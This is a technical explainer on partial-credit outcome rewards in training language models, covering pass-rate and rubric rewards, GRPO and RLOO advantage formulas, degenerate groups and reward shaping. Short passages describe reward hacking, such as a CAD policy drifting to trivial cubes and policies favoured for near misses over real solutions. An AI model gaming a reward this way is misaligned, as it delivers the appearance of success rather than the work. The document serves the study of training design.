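# Partial-credit outcome rewards: graded answers, test pass rates and rubric scores

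## What partial credit for outcomes means

Partial-credit outcome rewards are scores used in training language models. After a model finishes its attempt at a task, a grader scores the result once, and the score can be anywhere from failure to full success. The usual alternative is all-or-nothing scoring, which gives 1 for a fully correct result and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a programming problem has ten tests, and the model writes a program that passes seven of them. The binary reward is 0, because three tests fail. The pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests passed, is 0.7. In both cases, the tests run after the program is finished, and the model receives a single number.

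Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For each prompt $x$ it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. One complete response, sampled from the policy, is a rollout. A reward function $R(x,y)$ turns the rollout into a number, and reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ so as to raise the average of that number over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

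$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

In practice the algorithm usually samples several rollouts for the same prompt and makes the ones that score above their group's average more likely.

For some tasks, an ordinary program can compute $R$ by comparing an answer with the known one or by running code against unit tests, each of which tries the code on one case and reports pass or fail. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program can't check in this way whether an answer to a medical question is good, so the grader is often a second language model, called the judge. The judge scores the response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, each of which the response either meets or doesn't.

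Any of these rewards can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *ConCAD* (2026), a paper on turning images into programs for computer-aided design (CAD), describes how a policy rewarded only for code that runs drifts towards trivial shapes such as a cube. That reward is all-or-nothing, so reward hacking also happens without partial credit, but a graded score gives the policy more ways to earn some reward without succeeding.

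### Outcomes and processes

Both scores for the seven-test program are outcome rewards because they depend only on the finished program. A process reward judges the steps the model took to produce its answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They describe this as the first comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task. They gave feedback either on the final number alone or on each step of the reasoning, including the last.

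One of their examples shows how a check on the final number can miss a faulty step. The model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Its answer, 12, is right, but its working includes the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". An outcome reward gives this solution full marks.

Outcome feedback takes little labelling, though. Uesato and colleagues estimate one to four tokens per question (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with hundreds for a worked solution that the model can imitate. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) drew the same distinction and collected the more labour-intensive kind of feedback, with people labelling about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the harder MATH dataset. These labels trained reward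 models, which score solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the reward models to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are only indirect evidence about training policies.

The main theorem of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) states that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, learning from one verdict on the final outcome is statistically no harder than learning from a verdict on each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. A polynomial factor can still be very large when an attempt runs to thousands of steps, so we can conclude little from the theorem about any actual training run. It does weaken the case that grading the steps is the only way to fix an uninformative outcome reward.

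### Three questions about a reward

The outcome/process distinction combines properties of a reward that can vary separately: what the grader examines, when the score is due, and how many values the score can take. Here, a reward's resolution means the number of values its score can take.

The early work already contains mixed cases. For one of their reward models, Uesato and colleagues labeled every step, but each label recorded only whether the final answer was correct. Lightman and colleagues did roughly the reverse in a smaller experiment, giving each solution a single label that was "correct" only if every step passed a large reward model's check. They called this outcome supervision, but conceded that checking only the final answer is more explicitly outcome-based. How finely labels are graded also varies independently. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), each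 step gets a percentage, whereas human labels for steps had been 0 or 1.

Moving from a binary reward to a pass rate changes only the resolution of the score. With ten tests, for example, the grader runs the same tests at the same point, but the score has eleven possible values instead of two. In practice, a change of reward often alters more than the resolution. Replacing an answer check with a rubric also makes the grader examine things it ignored before, so if the model then improves, the improvement can't be attributed to the finer scale alone.

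A reward for each step falls outside the definition of partial credit, because it adds more verdicts without necessarily making any of them finer. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), for example, combines a reward for the whole proof with a reward for each tactic. Lean is a formal language in which a computer can check every part of a proof, and a tactic is a single command that advances the proof. Once one tactic contains an error, the method counts all later ones as erroneous too. This gives feedback at many points in the attempt and shows where the proof went wrong, but two values per tactic, sound or erroneous, would be enough to do that.

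A mark out of seven for a whole proof, by contrast, is partial credit. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used such marks in *QED-Nano* to train a 4-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to write olympiad-level proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from Google, wrote a marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for stating or proving an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn no points and caps some incomplete proofs at 5. A third model, the judge, is given the problem, the scheme and the proof, and returns a mark.

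The proof gets a single mark once it is finished, so Qu and colleagues call this an outcome reward, even though the checkpoints make it look like step-by-step grading. The steps are part of the product being graded. Qu and colleagues also praise the reward as "dense, informative feedback", having earlier listed "dense process rewards" among the techniques they do without. "Dense" in the first phrase means that the reward can take many values, while in the second it means that rewards are given at many points. Writers on partial credit use the word in both senses, often without saying which they mean.

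An outcome reward can cover an attempt with any number of actions. *RA-CAD* (2026) describes an agent that writes CAD code, runs it and critiques the result. The agent receives one final score for the whole sequence, which combines how similar its code is to a reference program with how closely the two programs' shapes match. Training on that score still adjusts the critiques, because they are part of the sequence.

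A rubric item that asks for a derivation is harder to classify. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions. Their paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommends that a rubric capture the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that a correct response needs. One such item might be "derives the dose from the patient's weight". It tests reasoning, but in timing and resolution it is an ordinary partial-credit reward, because the judge reads the finished response once and the item adds to the values that the total can take.

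The derivation shown in the final output may not be the one that produced the dose. Many models write a long reasoning trace before their final output, and a judge that reads only the output can't tell whether the model used the derivation to reach the dose or composed it afterwards. If the judge also reads the trace and scores the steps in it, the item is a process reward given at the end. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, makes a similar distinction between assessing the final response and assessing the intermediate steps, and treats the fineness of a rubric's criteria as a separate dimension. The dose item could fall into either category, depending on which text the judge receives. Classifying the item doesn't settle whether it changes the model's reasoning before the answer.

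### Scores as functions of the finished output

For a fixed problem, each kind of partial credit is a function of the finished output $y$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the pass rate on a problem with $K$ tests as the mean of the test results:

$$r_{\text{pass}}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

Here $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails, so the possible scores are $0, 1/K, 2/K$ and so on up to 1.

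For numerical answers the score should fall as the error grows. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, who trained a small model on mathematics problems with help from a larger one, measure closeness by

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat a - a| \,/\, \max(|a|, 1)}$$

where $a$ is the true answer and $\hat a$ the number extracted from the response. A response with no usable number scores 0. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 90 scores about 0.91 and an answer of 200 scores 0.5. (In their full reward this term applies only to wrong answers, and with a weight of its own.)

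A rubric gives a weighted sum. If the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and $c_j(y)$ is 1 when the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

$$r_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(y)$$

The pass rate is a rubric score in which each of the $K$ unit tests is a criterion with weight $1/K$. If the weights are unequal, the number of possible totals can grow quickly with the number of criteria. Seven pass-or-fail criteria allow up to 128 different totals.

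The binary reward is a special case of all this, and there are two ways to reach it. One is to shrink the rubric to a single criterion with weight 1, such as "the answer matches the known one" or "the program passes every test". Gunjal and colleagues make this observation to show that their method includes RLVR with a binary check. The other is to keep the graded score and set a threshold at full marks, as Li and colleagues do for code:

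$$R_{\text{bin}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{\text{pass}}(y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same threshold works for numerical closeness, since $p(y)$ reaches 1 only when the answer is exact.

A program that passes every test gets 1 under both a pass-rate reward and a binary reward, so the two can differ only on imperfect programs. That difference can still change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy always passes nine tests out of ten, and another passes all ten in half of its attempts and none in the rest. The first averages 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward, while the second averages 0.5 under both. The pass-rate reward therefore favours the first policy, even though it never solves the problem.

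Converting a graded score to a binary reward with a threshold loses information. A program that scores 0.7 can get a reward of 0, the same as a program that passes no tests. This matters little on easy problems, because the policy produces both successes and failures and can learn from the contrast. It matters more on hard problems, where most attempts fail. Lightman and colleagues noted that when nearly every solution contains an error, one more negative label adds very little information for training a reward model. Jha and Kumar complain that a solution with the right set-up and an arithmetic slip in the last line earns the same zero as an incoherent response.

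When a policy learns by comparing its own attempts, a binary reward provides no learning signal if none of the sampled programs passes every test, as Li and colleagues point out, because no attempt scores better than any other. This can be common on hard problems, since a policy that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail sixteen attempts in a row about 85 per cent of the time. A pass-rate reward may give those sixteen failures different scores, such as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and training can then move the policy towards the program that scored 0.9. That is an improvement if this program is closer to a correct one than the program that scored 0.2, but the definition of a pass rate doesn't guarantee that it is.

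## How a graded score changes what the model learns

How a score changes the model's weights depends on how it compares with the scores of other attempts at the same problem. Two common algorithms that make this comparison are group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). Neither needs the extra neural network that older methods train to predict rewards.

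### From scores to a weight update

For each prompt $x$, the trainer samples a group of $N$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the grader gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$. GRPO then computes the group's mean and standard deviation,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j-\mu)^2},$$

and gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how far its score lies above or below the average in units of the group's own spread:

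$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

In both cases the advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in its rollout. Writing $y_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, the update is

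$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Since $A_i$ carries no index for the token, a rollout's reasoning and its final answer get the same multiplier. (Working implementations also adjust for length, limit the size of each change, and often penalise drift from the starting model.)

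Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one problem. Three pass 20 per cent of the tests, four pass half, and one passes 80 per cent. The mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.198.

| Pass rate | Rollouts | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | −1.13 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1 | +1.89 | +0.43 |

All eight programs fail, so under a binary reward every advantage would be zero. Under the pass-rate reward, the model learns to write programs more like the best one and less like the three worst. It also becomes more likely to write the four programs that fail half their tests, because they are slightly better than the group's average.

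Subtracting an average may look like a distortion of the objective, but it isn't. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows in a short derivation, any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the rollout in question contributes nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

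Subtracting a baseline only makes the estimate less noisy, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout's own score. RLOO's baseline meets this condition, but the group mean $\mu$ doesn't, because it includes that score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that $r_i - \mu$ is exactly $(N-1)/N$ times the RLOO advantage, so the difference hardly matters. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, which a slightly larger learning rate makes up for. The division by $\sigma$ is therefore the one real difference between the two formulas.

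### Groups in which every score is the same

If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Such a group is degenerate. Under a binary reward its probability is easy to work out. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $N$ succeed with probability $p^N$ and all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

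$$P(\text{degenerate}) = p^N + (1-p)^N$$

If the policy solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and groups have eight attempts, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so about 85 per cent of groups contain no success.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems annotated with how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be degenerate, and still 17 per cent of groups of 64. No group size would have helped with the 4 per cent of problems that the model never solved or the 7.2 per cent that it always solved.

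Partial credit changes the calculation. If the score takes the value $v$ with probability $q_v$, the probability of a degenerate group becomes

$$P(\text{degenerate}) = \sum_v q_v^N$$

Suppose the policy still solves the problem 2 per cent of the time, but its failures now score 0.2 with probability 0.37, 0.5 with probability 0.49 and 0.8 with probability 0.12. The chance that eight rollouts all get the same score drops from 85 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The drop comes entirely from variation among the failures. If every failed program crashed and scored 0, the chance would stay at 85 per cent. Real programs do vary enough to matter. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that pass rates substantially reduced the share of degenerate groups on programming problems.

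The simplest alternative to a graded score is to keep the binary reward and sample more rollouts per problem. For the problem that the policy solves 2 per cent of the time, however, a group of 64 rollouts still contains no success 27 per cent of the time, and it takes 149 rollouts to bring that below 5 per cent. Bay and Yearick also found that a group needs 11 rollouts for its average update to reach 95 per cent of what a very large group would give if the policy solves the problem half the time, and 69 if it solves the problem 5 per cent of the time.

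Another option is to choose easier problems. Binary rewards vary most within a group when $p = 0.5$, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses this to decide which prompts get more rollouts. The drawback is that the problems that get fewer rollouts include the ones the model can't yet solve.

DAPO, a training system from 2025, discards degenerate groups instead. Bay and Yearick describe its "dynamic sampling" as drawing more prompts than it needs, discarding those whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and replacing them. The model learns nothing from a hard problem when its group is discarded. Bay and Yearick compared dynamic sampling with the alternatives in a simulation of 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable number controlling its success rate. Dynamic sampling raised success rates on the hardest problems fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The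 simulation leaves out transfer between problems, which a real model would have.

Discarding groups also skews the ones that remain. If the policy solves an easy problem 98 per cent of the time and the trainer drops every group of eight correct answers, nearly all the surviving groups have seven correct answers and one wrong, for a mean of 0.875. A correct answer then appears to beat the policy's average by about 0.13, when it actually beats it by 0.02. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this overestimate occurs on very easy prompts and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it.

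### What the division does to small differences

Dividing the scores of the eight earlier programs by ten gives 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.0425 and a standard deviation of about 0.0198. The GRPO advantages are still −1.13, +0.38 and +1.89, apart from a tiny difference due to the constant $\varepsilon$, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the change of scale. The RLOO advantages shrink tenfold.

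A GRPO update depends on the relative spacing of the scores and hardly at all on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose seven answers to a numerical question earn 0.90 for closeness and an eighth earns 0.91. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The group would get the same advantages if one rollout had solved the problem and the other seven had scored zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1 whatever the gap.

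The constant $\varepsilon$ sets a minimum for the denominator. *RC-GRPO* (2026), which studies agents that call tools, notes that when the rewards in a group are nearly identical, $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator and the learning signal vanishes. But $\varepsilon$ is there for numerical stability, and a value small enough for that purpose does little to stop small reward differences from producing large advantages. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the advantages in the 0.90 and 0.91 example would shrink by about 3 per cent.

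Whether normalization is harmful depends on whether the small differences in reward are real. If a unit test gives the same verdict every time, the differences it finds between programs are real, though not always important. A judge, however, may by chance give slightly different marks to two equally good answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus noise and concludes that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. *RAGEN-2* (2026) takes a different approach and reaches the compatible result that, under normalization, the lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

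The experiments broadly fit this account, though they come from quite different settings.

- On GSM8K, where an answer is right or wrong, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Removing the division, along with an adjustment for length, gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. That is within the variation between runs.
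- With a learned reward model as the grader, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained models to state their uncertainty faithfully. Removing the division raised the scores by 0.06 on average.
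- *GDPO* (2026) found the opposite on a tool-calling task with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format at all (0 per cent correct, against 76 per cent with standard GRPO), and its average accuracy was about a point lower.

*GDPO* cautions against removing the division every time scores are graded. The division can amplify a weak but real signal, but it also amplifies noise.

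The division also changes how much each problem counts. For a binary reward with $k$ successes in a group of $N$, Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect rollouts. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. A group with one success in eight then gets a multiplier 44 per cent as large as an evenly split group's. With the division, it gets 66 per cent. GRPO therefore puts relatively more effort into problems at the extremes, where the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. In the limit of large groups, it no longer maximises the average success rate $p$ but the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

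That formula doesn't carry over to partial credit. With a binary reward, the success rate determines the standard deviation of the scores, but graded scores with a mean of 0.5 can have any standard deviation from 0 to 0.5. Two problems with the same average score can therefore receive very different weights. Bay and Yearick leave non-binary rewards for later work.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

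An algorithm that compares rollouts needs some spread in their scores, and several recent papers try to say how much this matters for speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward models that learn from people's preferences to score responses. The reward variance, in their terms, is the variance of the scores that a reward gives to the policy's own outputs on a prompt. Their first theorem says that the time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

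$$t = \Omega\!\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy before training, and $\Omega$ marks a lower bound, up to factors that don't depend on the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. When all the likely outputs score about the same, the gradient is close to zero. The proof shows that its higher-order derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

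A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They treated one strong reward model as the ground truth, then made a version that ranked responses identically but with scores closer together. When they trained the policy with RLOO, its ground-truth reward rose much more slowly with this version than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the ground-truth reward.

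In the first couple of passes, training on some of the inaccurate reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under these models and could fall, which Razin and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The result is therefore about speed over a limited run, and it doesn't justify preferring a wrong score because it varies more.

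The theory implies that partial credit can either help or slow learning. In the example above, where the policy solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and its failures score 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the binary reward has a variance of 0.020 and the graded one has 0.045, which favours the graded reward. If the policy instead solves a problem half the time and every failure scores 0.8, the binary variance is 0.25 and the graded variance is only 0.01. A success then scores 0.2 more than a failure instead of 1 more, so an RLOO update is five times smaller. Partial credit can therefore slow learning on problems where the policy often succeeds and its failures are near misses. GRPO avoids this in the example because dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages that a binary reward would have given.

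Artificially raising the variance doesn't help much. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, but, as Razin and colleagues point out, it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In their preliminary trials, rescaling left the trends unchanged. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead solves an optimisation problem to find adjusted rewards with more variance under the starting policy, then runs GRPO on those. The paper cites Razin and colleagues' theorem as a reason to expect faster training, but the theorem gives only a lower bound, which shows that low variance makes learning slow and leaves open whether high variance makes it fast. The bound also assumes exact gradients, which no training run has, and Razin and colleagues leave its use in designing verifiable rewards to future work.

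*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that tests a similar idea with an outcome reward. Models were trained to produce one particular line from a film and rewarded only for the exact line. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced the line about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting rate, but the formula for degenerate groups would lead us to expect the smaller model's failure.

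Clay and colleagues also tried a graded reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate an output from the target. They conclude that a reward that is both dense and correct can teach a model to do something it almost never did before. Edit distance is correct in this sense when there is a single known string to reproduce, because each edit that shortens the distance brings the output nearer to success, whereas an output can pass more tests without being any nearer to a correct solution.

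### When the best policy depends on the reward

Partial credit can affect which policy training produces, as well as how quickly the policy improves, because a pass-rate reward can favour a policy that never solves the problem. For example, it would favour policy A, which writes a simple program that always passes nine tests out of ten, over policy B, which attempts a harder algorithm and passes all ten tests 60 per cent of the time and only two otherwise.

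| | Average pass rate | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The pass-rate reward favours A, and the binary reward favours B.

The same conflict also occurs within a single group. If a policy that mixes the two approaches produces five simple programs and three ambitious ones, and two of the ambitious programs pass every test while the third passes only two tests, the mean pass rate is 0.8375. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage is +0.16 for each full pass, +0.06 for each simple program and −0.64 for the failed ambitious program. The full passes have the highest advantages, but all three ambitious programs share the early tokens that commit them to the harder algorithm, and their advantages add up to −0.31. The simple programs' advantages add up to +0.31. Under a binary reward, the totals would be +1.25 for the ambitious approach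 and −1.25 for the simple one. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these totals but not their signs.

The conflict disappears if the policy can learn to get the harder algorithm right every time. A policy that always earns full marks averages 1 under both rewards, the highest possible average, and no other policy can reach it. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies whenever only fully correct outputs receive 1 and the model can produce such an output with certainty on every prompt.

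The second condition is hard to meet, particularly for a small model on hard problems. Even where it holds, training may not produce ambitious programs that work. As the policy shifts towards the simple approach, it samples fewer ambitious programs and has fewer chances to learn how to fix them.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ breaks the agreement too. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, then the best unrestricted policy is proportional to

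$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing a program that passes every test, rather than one that passes nine in ten, by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ under the pass-rate reward and by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ under the binary one. The two rewards therefore have different optimal policies even on a problem that the model could learn to solve perfectly.

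One fix is to give partial credit less weight, so that a full pass scores 1 and a failure scores $w$ times its pass rate. Policy A then averages $0.9w$ and policy B averages $0.6 + 0.08w$, so B scores higher when $w$ is below about 0.73. This works under RLOO, but under GRPO the smaller weight has an effect only in groups that contain a full pass. In a group without one, where partial credit matters most, every score carries the same factor $w$, and dividing by $\sigma$ cancels it. With $w = 0.1$, the eight failed programs from the first example still get advantages of −1.13, +0.38 and +1.89.

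### Why reward shaping theory doesn't rescue the final score

There is an older result about adding rewards without changing the best policy, and people sometimes have it in mind when they call partial credit "shaping". Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to each state the learner can be in. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward

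$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy for any choice of $\Phi$, however poor.

To see why, set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the extra rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps. The intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

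All rollouts for one prompt share the starting state $s_0$. If every finished output $s_T$ has zero potential, these rollouts all get the same total bonus, so the bonus can't affect which policy is best.

The condition on finished outputs is necessary when attempts end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits it to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one, so any potential in the final state stays in the total and can change the optimal policy.

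A partial score for a failed output sits in that place. If $\Phi(s_T)$ is the pass rate, the whole pass rate stays in the total, and policy A again beats policy B. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of change to the reward is safe except rescaling it by a positive factor. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the learner from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which attempts get the highest total reward.

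A trainer could keep the guarantee by using a proper potential, with zero at the end, but this would have no effect when each rollout gets a single total reward. Every rollout in the group would gain the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the mean would remove it. *Length Value Model* (2026), which works out this kind of shaping for language models, describes it as redistributing the signal over individual tokens while leaving the final criterion unchanged. That can help an algorithm that credits rewards to separate steps, but GRPO and RLOO as described here give every token in a rollout the same advantage. In these algorithms, partial credit can affect learning only by changing how finished attempts compare with one another, and Ng and colleagues' theorem does not cover that kind of change.

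## Rewarding the fraction of unit tests passed

Programming is the easiest place to try partial credit, because the grader already runs unit tests and only has to count how many pass. For example, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write both programs and tests, and rewarded each program by the number of trusted tests it passed. Once the scores are normalized, this has the same effect as rewarding the pass rate.

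A plain pass rate counts every test equally. To make some tests count for more, the trainer can give test $k$ a weight $w_k$:

$$r_w(y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, scores tests in groups, an idea taken from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where each problem has subtasks worth separate points. Several models first attempt every problem many times. The trainer then sorts the tests into difficulty groups by how often those attempts passed them, and gives each group a score. Under the soft scheme, a program earns an equal share of the group's score for each test it passes. Under the strict scheme, it earns a group's score only if it passes every test in that group and in all the easier ones.

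Suppose a problem has six easy tests worth 0.2 in total, three medium tests worth 0.3 and one hard test worth 0.5. (These values are invented for illustration.)

| Program | Pass rate | Soft | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all easy tests and two medium ones | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fails one easy test and passes the rest | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 |

The second program probably has a small bug in an otherwise sound algorithm. The soft scheme gives it nearly full credit and the strict scheme gives it none, so two reasonable interpretations of "weight by difficulty" can rank the same programs in opposite orders.

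*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the square of the fraction of tests a program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, a program that first fails on the sixth scores 0.25 and one that first fails on the tenth scores 0.81, so later tests are worth more than earlier ones.

As Li and colleagues point out, *MiMo* evaluates its reward only briefly, as one part of a larger training recipe.

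### Pass rate against the binary reward

Li and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in the reward for each of three models. They trained the models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others, all from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, two collections of contest-style problems. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an ordinary instruction-following model. Each run lasted 768 updates, and each update used 16 fresh rollouts for each of 64 problems. No run had a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

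The results below are percentages, averaged over the test problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
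| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GRPO, the pass-rate reward had a clear early lead, which then disappeared. Under RLOO, the early lead was much weaker. Li and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the gaps between partial passes when full passes are scarce.

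At the end of training, pass@1 differed by 0.3 points or less in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead in the other. Pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own. In the first row, for example, the binary-trained model solved 15 test problems that the other model never solved in 16 attempts, and the reverse happened on 8 problems. If neither reward were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The agreement across the four rows is better evidence, although they share the same test problems.

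The training problems are better evidence of whether partial credit lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve with a binary reward. Both models solved 2,650 of them and both failed on 774. Only one model solved each of the remaining 97, about 3 per cent, and these were split almost evenly between the two.

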